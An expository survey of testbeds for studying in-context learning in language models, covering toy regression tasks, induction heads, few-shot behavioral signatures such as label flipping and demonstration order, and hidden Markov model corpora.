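# Testbeds for in-context learning between toy tasks and full language model pretraining

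## In-context learning and the gap between toy tasks and real language models

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers still disagree about how it works and why it appears. Much of the theory comes from very small models that learn artificial problems such as linear regression. Real language models learn from a large part of the readable internet, which makes them hard to experiment on. Researchers have built a range of testbeds between these two extremes, using training setups that stand in for a real language model but are small and controlled enough for experiments. The builders of competing testbeds disagree about which features of a real language model a testbed must reproduce.

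### Language models and few-shot prompts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers that pretraining sets. The weights start out random. The model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and after each batch of predictions an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, the measure of prediction error. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), was pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

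Most of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small feed-forward network. At each position in the text, an attention head scores that position and the ones before it for relevance, averages their contents weighted by those scores, and adds the result to that position's vector. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a transformer can learn from examples in its prompt only through its attention heads.

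A few-shot prompt is a handful of demonstrations (worked input-output examples) followed by a new input. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a short one:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog", although nothing in the prompt mentions French, English or translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations in its few-shot prompts. A one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. On the TriviaQA question set, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

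Brown and colleagues carefully use "learning" in a way that leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one from its training. These possibilities are usually called task learning and task recognition. Recognition is quite plausible for French nouns, since web text presumably contains many bilingual word lists, but not for a newly invented cipher.

### Induction heads

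The best-known proposed mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position a record of the previous token. The head in the later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it also works on random tokens in an order that never occurred in training.

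Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They have causal evidence for small models with attention but no feed-forward networks, where knocking out the heads greatly reduces in-context learning. They describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, rather than by few-shot accuracy.

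Later work suggests that the two measures depend most on different attention heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three trained models, removing induction heads harmed the later-token measure more than removing function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task in the demonstrations. On 19 few-shot tasks, removing function-vector heads did more harm. However, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences without their induction heads, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept only a little of its accuracy advantage. The most likely explanation is that induction heads matter most when the test is closest to copying. If so, a model trained in a testbed can develop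 working induction heads without reproducing few-shot learning.

Copying and rule-following usually produce the same answer, so accuracy does not distinguish them. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which they produce different answers. A prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It shows the form for "big one" and asks for "big many" on the new word "wug". Copying the closest demonstration gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six strongly favored the copied answer, eight strongly favored the correct one, and three fell in between. Model size does not explain the grouping, since Pythia-12B copies while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, applies the definitions. The term "in-context learning" may well cover several abilities, which complicates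 any claim that a testbed has reproduced it.

### The toy regression task

In 2022 Garg and colleagues swapped the hard question about GPT-3, which tasks it can learn from a prompt and how these relate to its training data, for one with a clean answer: is it possible to train a transformer to learn a given class of functions in context? Their main case is linear functions. For each training sequence they draw a random weight vector w and a series of random inputs x, all of them vectors of 20 numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and compute f(x) = w·x. The sequence alternates inputs and outputs:

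x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ₊₁, f(xₖ₊₁)

At every x the transformer predicts y = f(x) from the pairs so far. Training minimizes the squared error, averaged over all of these predictions:

loss = mean over i = 0, …, k of ( M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) )²

Here M is the model's output. The loss includes every y, even the first, which the model can only guess, but not the x's. Each sequence has a new w, so remembering an old one helps little.

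Garg and colleagues trained the small model (12 layers, 9.5 million parameters) from scratch, without any text. They compared it with least squares, the classical method for fitting a linear rule, which is optimal here and recovers w exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's normalized error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because a model that picked the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have had an error of about 0.2. In another run with only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the transformer did about as well, although the best stored vector would have given an error of about 0.5. Similar training also worked for sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

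Theorists quickly adopted the setup because the optimal answer is known and the mathematics is tractable. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that as a transformer processes the prompt, its layers reduce error step by step, as an optimizer does in training, with the demonstrations as training data. One layer of simplified attention is enough for one such step. In a survey of open problems, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call the regression framework particularly influential and the gradient-descent hypothesis still debated. They add that most rigorous results concern linear regression, single-layer linear attention, or both.

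### Where the toy task departs from a language model

Real language models differ from this setup in three respects. First, the toy loss rewards in-context learning directly, whereas real models learn to use demonstrations as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. This is the distinction between trained-for and emergent in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that toy training, unlike pretraining on ordinary text, uses the same restricted family of tasks as the later test.

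Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, make the same distinction and expect emergent in-context learning to generalize further. They cite a model trained on linear and cosine functions that could not handle a composition of the two. They also concede that recent robotics work casts doubt on the distinction, because models trained for in-context learning have succeeded well outside their training conditions.

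The toy inputs are also vectors rather than words, and an output such as 0.73 has no meaning beyond its value. A label such as "positive" in a prompt about film reviews has many associations from pretraining, which the demonstrations can match or contradict. A regression model has no such associations, so researchers cannot use it to study what happens when demonstrations conflict with pretraining.

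Finally, every training sequence in the toy data is a list of demonstrations in the same layout as the test prompt. Shen and colleagues argue that this builds an expectation of input-output pairs into the model. Most web text doesn't have this layout, so the interesting question about GPT-3 is how a model trained on web text comes to treat a list of pairs as a task. The regression setup can't answer that question because its models are trained only on such lists.

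### Why neither extreme is enough

Findings from the toy task may not transfer to real language models. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) use the framework in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, but say it remains to be seen whether its insights extend to pretrained language models. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, where they consider results from synthetic data and toy-sized transformers hard to scale up to models of real text.

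In real language models, testing whether a feature of the text produces in-context learning requires removing that feature and pretraining again, preferably more than once. Maleki and colleagues describe the experiments behind scaling laws (formulas that relate loss to model and data size) as extraordinarily costly, which keeps much of the research community from running them. They also put today's corpora at the scale of the accessible internet. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a small corpus for similar reasons: real pretraining data are messy, and in-context learning had until then required large datasets and large models.

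A huge corpus also makes test results harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues note that with billions or trillions of training tokens, even someone with the full corpus cannot completely rule out that it contains a test item or something close to it. They therefore built patterns out of random tokens and tested Pythia, a public family of models with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The models continued these patterns, which memorization can hardly explain. They did worse when the tokens were rare, which would not happen if they were applying a purely symbolic rule. Researchers can use checkpoints to see when an ability appears, but they need further training runs to find out which part of the data caused it.

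### Five views and three questions

Several kinds of testbed try to keep the control of the toy task and lose less of the language model. The views on which of them is right are roughly these:

- Hidden document structure is enough. For Xie and colleagues, a model that has learned to infer the unseen theme of a document will also infer the task that a set of demonstrations shares. Their corpus GINC comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a visible token from each.
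- Artificial data will do, provided they are rich enough. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, object that such corpora ignore the way language recombines its parts, and generate documents from a grammar. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, train only on the output of computer programs and still find in-context learning on held-out tasks.
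- The testbed needs simple sentences of real English, as in TinyStories, the corpus of child-level stories by Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*. They built it to study coherent writing in very small models, and its appeal here is that it keeps grammar, facts and some reasoning while cutting breadth.
- The testbed should start from a pretrained model. Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the weights of GPT-2 frozen, trained only a new input layer, and tested the result on synthetic true-or-false functions.
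- Only ordinary pretraining shows ordinary in-context learning. Shen and colleagues hold that results from models trained for the ability are weak evidence about models in which it emerged, and that studies should stay close to real language models.

The disagreement is about three questions, one of which is how a model reacts to the labels and the order of its demonstrations. Breslow and colleagues shuffle the outputs among the inputs and credit a model with few-shot learning only if it is more accurate with the true pairs. Order matters for the gradient-descent hypothesis. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but Shen and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations changes the predictions of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta.

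Theories also differ on whether in-context learning extends to tasks absent from training. The theory of Xie and colleagues assumes that the hidden setting behind the prompt belongs to the family that produced the training documents, so the model selects from what it has already learned. Hahn and Goyal expect the model to recombine familiar operations into tasks that never appeared whole in training. A testbed with no recombination in its data cannot be used to test which account is right.

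Size and architecture are the last point of dispute. Few-shot accuracy in the GPT-3 family rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, and a good testbed should show a similar pattern. Small and large experiments give different results on architecture. In small-scale tests by Bhattamishra and colleagues, several networks without attention did almost as well as transformers on most tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares transformers at real pretraining scale with linear models, which replace standard attention to reduce computation. In a retrieval task with 500 tokens of background text, linear models with 1.3 billion parameters scored as low as 72.5% accuracy, while transformers scored at least 99.5%. Much longer training or a better data mix might still close that gap.

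## How few-shot prompting behaves in released language models

To judge whether a testbed is realistic, researchers mostly compare it with real models on behavioral signatures, which are measurable patterns in how models respond to few-shot prompts. The best-known signatures come from experiments between 2020 and 2023 on GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Adding demonstrations usually raised accuracy, reordering them could change it drastically, and randomizing their labels lowered it surprisingly little. Reversing all the labels lowered accuracy far more in some large models than in small ones. Several of these patterns have since weakened, so a testbed that matches GPT-3 may not match a 2026 model.

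### What makes a good signature

A good signature holds across several generations of models. A testbed that reproduces a pattern found only in GPT-3 resembles one model from 2020, but most of the theory is meant to apply more broadly.

The pattern also shouldn't follow trivially from the testbed's design. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions makes smaller errors as the prompt gets longer, and GPT-3 usually does too. But the first model's training loss rewards this behavior, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two models work alike.

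Finally, a signature should distinguish between rival explanations. Task recognition and task learning both predict that correct demonstrations help, so a testbed could reproduce that benefit through either one. To tell them apart, researchers need prompts for which the two predict different answers.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews, followed by a fifth for the model to label, "A delight from start to finish". The experimenter can label the four reviews correctly, at random, with every label flipped, or with arbitrary words.

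| | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm and very funny" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Two hours of boredom" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "The whole cast is superb" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "I walked out halfway" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Pure recognizer's answer | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
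| Pure learner's answer | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

A pure task recognizer uses the demonstrations only to identify the task as sentiment classification with the answers "positive" and "negative". It then applies what it learned in pretraining, so the pairing of reviews and labels makes no difference. A pure task learner ignores the meaning of the label words and relies on the pairs, though it still needs pretraining to identify similar reviews. With flipped labels, it answers "negative" for good reviews. The random labels in the table pair each kind of review once with each label, so the learner has no rule to infer.

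Real models fall somewhere in between. As a rough model, suppose that a language model acts as the learner on a share s of the test reviews and as the recognizer on the rest, and that it has accuracy a with correct labels. If accuracy always means agreement with the true labels, and the two labels are equally common, then:

accuracy with random labels = a − s(a − ½)

accuracy with flipped labels = a − s(2a − 1)

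Flipping labels therefore lowers accuracy twice as much as randomizing them, which makes it the more sensitive test. A drop of two or three points from random labels is easy to dismiss as noise.

### Accuracy and the number of demonstrations

Brown and colleagues found that demonstrations greatly improved GPT-3's scores on some tasks but made little difference on others. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On the Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to, it scored 88.3% zero-shot, 89.7% one-shot and 88.6% few-shot.

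Zero-shot prompts sometimes beat one-shot prompts. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short text, GPT-3 fell from 78.9% zero-shot to 78.1% one-shot. The drop was larger on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot. The LAMBADA demonstrations used a fill-in-the-blank layout, and Brown and colleagues suggest that models need several examples to recognize it. Few-shot prompts in this layout lowered the score of the smallest model in the family by almost 20 points.

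In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that such drops can also have an unrelated cause, the model's tendency to repeat the label of its only demonstration. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topic labels, accuracy fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% one-shot.

In recent models, the gain from demonstrations depends heavily on how well the model does without them. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared zero-shot and four-shot prompts on five text-classification datasets. When a GPT-5 model answered directly, without written reasoning, demonstrations added only 0.6 to 1.5 points to zero-shot scores between 83% and 95%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, gained about 12 points on each of two datasets that require more interpretation, one of them on sarcasm, but lost 3 points on a question-classification dataset. Larger GPT-3 models tended to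 gain more from demonstrations than smaller ones, but here the stronger model gained less, probably in part because it had less room to improve.

The change is clearer on mathematics problems, where the demonstrations are worked solutions that contain reasoning as well as an answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) first corrected a scoring error. Common evaluation software took the last number in the output as the model's answer, although zero-shot prompts asked the model to put its answer in a marked box, so zero-shot prompting looked worse than it was. After the correction, eight worked solutions gave strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B no reliable advantage over an instruction to reason step by step, but the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B still gained significantly.

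Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the tokens in the worked solutions with "XXX". The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, which suggests that the model made little use of the solutions' content. On MATH, a set of harder problems, however, the same model did slightly better with six worked solutions from a stronger model than it did zero-shot.

Demonstrations can even hurt performance. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples from the dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialized for reasoning. With examples written by a model, the most advanced reasoning model tested still scored below its zero-shot result. The paper's explanation is that adapting to the style and format of the examples distracts the model from a problem it could already solve.

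These results don't show that recent models have lost the ability to learn from a prompt, because the tasks are familiar to them and an instruction is enough to identify each one. But accuracy that rises with more demonstrations is a poor criterion for testbeds. On several standard tasks, accuracy now levels off or falls as demonstrations are added, and many testbeds train models directly to produce the rise. A model that only recognizes familiar tasks would also show the same rise, since more demonstrations make a task easier to identify.

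The early curves also stop at fairly short prompts. GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens, while some windows now hold millions (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026, *Information Abundance Paradox*). A prompt that long could contain thousands of demonstrations, and extrapolating from four or eight examples to such many-shot prompts would be unsafe.

### The order of the demonstrations

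In 2021 Zhao and colleagues prompted a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with four labeled film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. They tested ten sets of reviews, each in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, close to that of the best systems of the time.

They attribute much of this to two biases. The model favored labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels near its end. The recency bias could be the stronger of the two. When the prompt had three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative.

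To measure the bias of a given prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test review with "N/A". An unbiased model should then give each label a probability of 50%, but in one example GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label received for "N/A":

corrected score of label y = p(y | prompt, test review) / p(y | prompt, "N/A")

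The answer is the label with the highest corrected score. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made accuracy more stable across prompts.

However, the correction doesn't remove the order effect. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) applied it to the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) and still saw large differences between orders. They also found that a good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with that GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller one. A bias toward the last label can't fully explain this, unless its strength also varies between models.

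On some tasks, accuracy varied less across prompts for larger models. On SST-2, Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 10.7 points across prompts for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 0.6 points for the 175-billion-parameter one. On Subj, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, the standard deviation was higher for the larger model, at 7.3 points compared with 2.9. But the smaller model's average accuracy on Subj was 49.1%, which is chance level, so reordering the examples could not lower it much. The figures for the largest model are also uncertain because, to save money, Lu and colleagues used only two sets of examples with 12 orders each.

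Recent models are still sensitive to the order of demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 of them, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemma-3 with 27 billion, plus GPT-5 nano. For each dataset, they combined ten sets of demonstrations with ten orders. Reordering a fixed set gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points from changing the set. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than the average model, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders.

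This isn't directly comparable to the 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found, which is the difference between the best and worst orders in an extreme case. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of 24 orders would differ by roughly 8 points. A closer comparison is possible on AG News, a dataset with four news topics. Lu and colleagues measured standard deviations of 7 to 12 points on it in the GPT-2 models and 1.7 in the largest GPT-3 model, while Li and colleagues measured 2.7 on average. The two studies' prompts and models differ in other ways, but small models seem to have become much steadier, though not steadier than the largest GPT-3 model from 2020.

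Order sensitivity is therefore fairly stable, at least in its weaker form. It is also evidence against whole-batch gradient descent, but it does not distinguish recognition from learning, because either could give more weight to recent examples. Transformers receive tokens in order, so some sensitivity is likely in almost any testbed. A testbed that favors the last label, as GPT-3 did, is better evidence than one whose accuracy only varies with the order of the examples.

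### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones hurt performance surprisingly little. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The paper tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. It scored each model both by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label.

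Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Using unrelated text as the inputs lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, which is close to how the pure recognizer would use them.

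The result is best read narrowly. Min and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, and bad labels can do little to lower a score that is already near chance. They ran GPT-3 on only six datasets. Random labels are also a mild test, since about half of them are correct when there are two options. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fell by nearly 10 points, though it was still higher than with no demonstrations.

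Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, showed that the result also depends on size. They define task recognition as prediction that uses the inputs and the labels but not their pairing:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

Random labels remove the information in the input-label pairing, so any remaining accuracy comes from task recognition. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that hinted at the task. They randomly reassigned these new labels for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative".

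They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, and it stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and prompt length. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Since accuracy with correct labels also rose with model size, random labels reduced accuracy more in larger models. The small losses that Min and colleagues reported come mostly from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

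Other work from the period also questions whether labels matter so little, but does not agree on how much a prompt can change. Yoo and colleagues ran similar tests in 2022 but, according to Pan and colleagues, did not look closely at model size or the number of demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a prompt cannot fully overcome the label relationships a model learned in pretraining.

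In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. Testing only the final checkpoint of a testbed model could therefore miss an earlier stage at which the model behaved quite differently.

For testbeds, the most interesting case in the experiments of Min and colleagues is MetaICL, a GPT-2 model further trained on in-context learning. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. The toy regression models are also trained directly for in-context learning, yet they depend completely on the pairing of inputs and outputs, because nothing else in the prompt reveals the function. So how much a model trained this way relies on the pairs depends partly on whether it can get the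 answer some other way. A large drop from random labels is a trivial result in a testbed whose labels are meaningless tokens, and a small drop is informative only if the model could have used the pairs.

### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes the standard test with flipped labels. The researchers used six datasets with two labels each and put 16 demonstrations per label in the prompt. As they flipped more labels, small models changed their answers only slightly. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% of random guessing. By the rough formula above, it followed the demonstrations on about five inputs in six.

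No GPT-3 model's accuracy fell clearly below 50%, even at 175 billion parameters. The paper describes this as removing the influence of pretraining without overriding it. Accuracy for Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. In a separate test with the labels "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a textual entailment task, only the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance.

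Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models cannot learn flipped labels from a few demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

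His accuracy figures are more useful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as follows with eight demonstrations:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

The SST-2 result is about the same as the largest GPT-3 model's, though Llama is about one-twentieth the size and saw a quarter as many demonstrations. By the rough formula, Llama followed the flipped pairs on about half of the reviews. But a score near 50% is hard to interpret, since a model that always gives the same label would also score about 50%. On sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy was still falling when Krishna Kumar stopped adding examples. With 32 demonstrations,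 as in the 2023 experiments, the same model might well have scored below chance.

On QQP, demonstrations with flipped labels raised accuracy by 31 points over zero-shot. The model apparently gained more from seeing the form of the task than it lost from seeing wrong answers. This is the effect that Min and colleagues described, here in a much newer model and with every label wrong. The model looks like a recognizer on one dataset and partly like a learner on another, so a single average over datasets is a poor target for a testbed.

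Flipped labels separate recognition from learning better than the other tests because a model that only recognizes the task gives the opposite answer from one that learns the labels in the prompt. But the test requires label words that already mean something to the model, so it cannot be used with the toy regression task or any testbed with meaningless labels.

Arbitrary labels separate the two less cleanly. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may connect a new symbol to a concept it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. In the example prompt, a model could recognize sentiment classification and learn only that "foo" stands for "positive".

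### Model size and training

The early papers attribute the ability to follow new labels mainly to model size, and a testbed builder might reasonably look for the same trend, but the best-known comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training. OpenAI did not publish the size of text-davinci-002. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that it is about the same size as GPT-3. If those estimates are right, the difference between 22.5% and chance comes from training.

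Mueller and colleagues gave models eight demonstrations of turning a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The demonstrations fitted two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. For "The dogs that have eaten haven't slept", only the first rule gives "Haven't the dogs that have eaten slept?" CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters and extra training on code, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these sentences. Across models, the pretraining data and the type of fine-tuning explained more of the differences than size did. In the copy-or-compose test on 17 models, size did not explain the grouping.

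Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, has a mixed effect. In the 2023 experiments with flipped labels, the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below chance, although the original versions did. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 points higher than the original. Tuning apparently made the models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the old ones, and this reliance had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

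Different training can reverse this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning on tasks whose natural labels were replaced with arbitrary symbols. At every model size tested, the tuned models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones, although their tuning data contained none. In 2026, Yang and colleagues got a related result with SmolLM2, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rewrote real documents as exercises that define a label and then use it. Fine-tuning on these exercises raised accuracy on three unseen datasets when the prompt used made-up labels or swapped the meanings of the real ones.

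The effect extends beyond labels. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. At every size, models tuned with a larger share of documents relevant to the subject relied more on documents at test time, even when those documents supported a wrong answer.

Testbed models usually get only pretraining, so the fairest comparison is with base models, which are released models with no later tuning. But much of the recent evidence comes from tuned models. Cheng and colleagues used only tuned models for their mathematics results, and most of the models Krishna Kumar tested were tuned. If a testbed model follows flipped labels more readily than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cause may be Llama's tuning rather than a flaw in the testbed's data.

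## The view that hidden document structure is enough: corpora from hidden Markov models

A biography usually gives a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a language model predicts the next word better if it identifies the text as a biography. Xie and colleagues argue that in-context learning arises because a model learns during pretraining to infer a document's hidden theme, which they call its concept. The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it and continue the pattern. In their example, a prompt has the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

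This view would explain how in-context learning arises without any lists of demonstrations in the training data, which the toy regression task cannot explain. It also suggests why random labels did so little harm in the experiments of Min and colleagues. The inputs alone are evidence about the concept, so wrong labels corrupt only part of the evidence.

A more recent version of the view is stronger still. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that the ability is a mathematical consequence of predicting the next token well. The training loss is a sum over positions in the text. At position ℓ, no model can have a lower average loss than h(ℓ), the uncertainty that remains about that token once the earlier ones are known. If the statistics of the text do not change with position, then:

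h(ℓ + 1) ≤ h(ℓ)

A model that minimizes the loss must therefore do at least as well with more context. How much the context helps depends on the data. Earlier tosses of a biased coin don't help predict the next one. In a sequence of 0s and 1s that never has two 1s in a row, only the previous token helps. When each sequence comes from one of several separate sources, the model must also infer which one, and the loss can keep falling for much longer. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on small artificial sources of these kinds, and the loss at each position converged to the predicted curve.

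However, their result covers only text from the training distribution, and they define in-context learning as a loss that falls with more context. Few-shot prompts differ from typical training documents, and the theory of Xie and colleagues is more useful here because it addresses that difference.

### Generating a document and a prompt

In the theory, a hidden Markov model generates every pretraining document as follows:

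1. Draw a concept θ at random from a family of concepts, according to a prior p(θ).
2. Use θ to set the transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one.
3. Start in some hidden state, emit a token, move to the next state, and repeat until the document is complete.

A prompt uses the same machinery but restarts it for every example:

1. Choose one concept θ* for the whole prompt.
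2. Draw a starting state for the first example from a separate start distribution.
3. Run the hidden Markov model under θ* for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input x and the last one is the output y.
4. Add a delimiter, such as a line break, and go back to step 2 for the next example.
5. After n examples, add a test input without its output.

The result has this form, with "|" as the delimiter:

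x₁ y₁ | x₂ y₂ | … | xₙ yₙ | x_test

Each example in the prompt is normal text, but the transitions between examples are so unusual that the whole prompt is improbable under the pretraining distribution. In a biography, "German" might lead to "physicist", but it would very rarely lead to "Mahatma Gandhi". Standard theorems about Bayesian inference typically assume that observations are independent or come from the distribution that the model describes. Neither assumption holds for a prompt, so Xie and colleagues had to prove that inference still works.

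### Inferring the concept

The proof assumes that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution p exactly. Its prediction is then the posterior predictive distribution:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

The model averages the predictions under each concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. If nearly all the weight falls on θ*, the model predicts as if that concept were given. Xie and colleagues call this implicit Bayesian inference. A perfect next-token predictor produces this average automatically, so the model needs no separate inference step.

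To see whether the weight does end up on θ*, they compare every other concept with it:

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

Ignoring the prior, the weight of θ relative to θ* is exp(n · rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) converges to a negative number, this weight shrinks exponentially as the prompt gets longer.

For a simple example, suppose there are two concepts, equally likely at the outset. Each demonstration is 3 times likelier under the true concept than under the wrong one. The joins are improbable under both, but each is 2 times likelier under the wrong one. Every demonstration with its join then multiplies the odds in favor of the true concept by 3/2, and after ten of them the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the joins cost a factor of 4 instead, the multiplier is 3/4 and the inference goes wrong:

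| Demonstrations | Joins cost a factor of 2 | Joins cost a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for the true concept | 1.3 to 1 against |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 for | 4.2 to 1 against |
| 10 | 58 to 1 for | 18 to 1 against |

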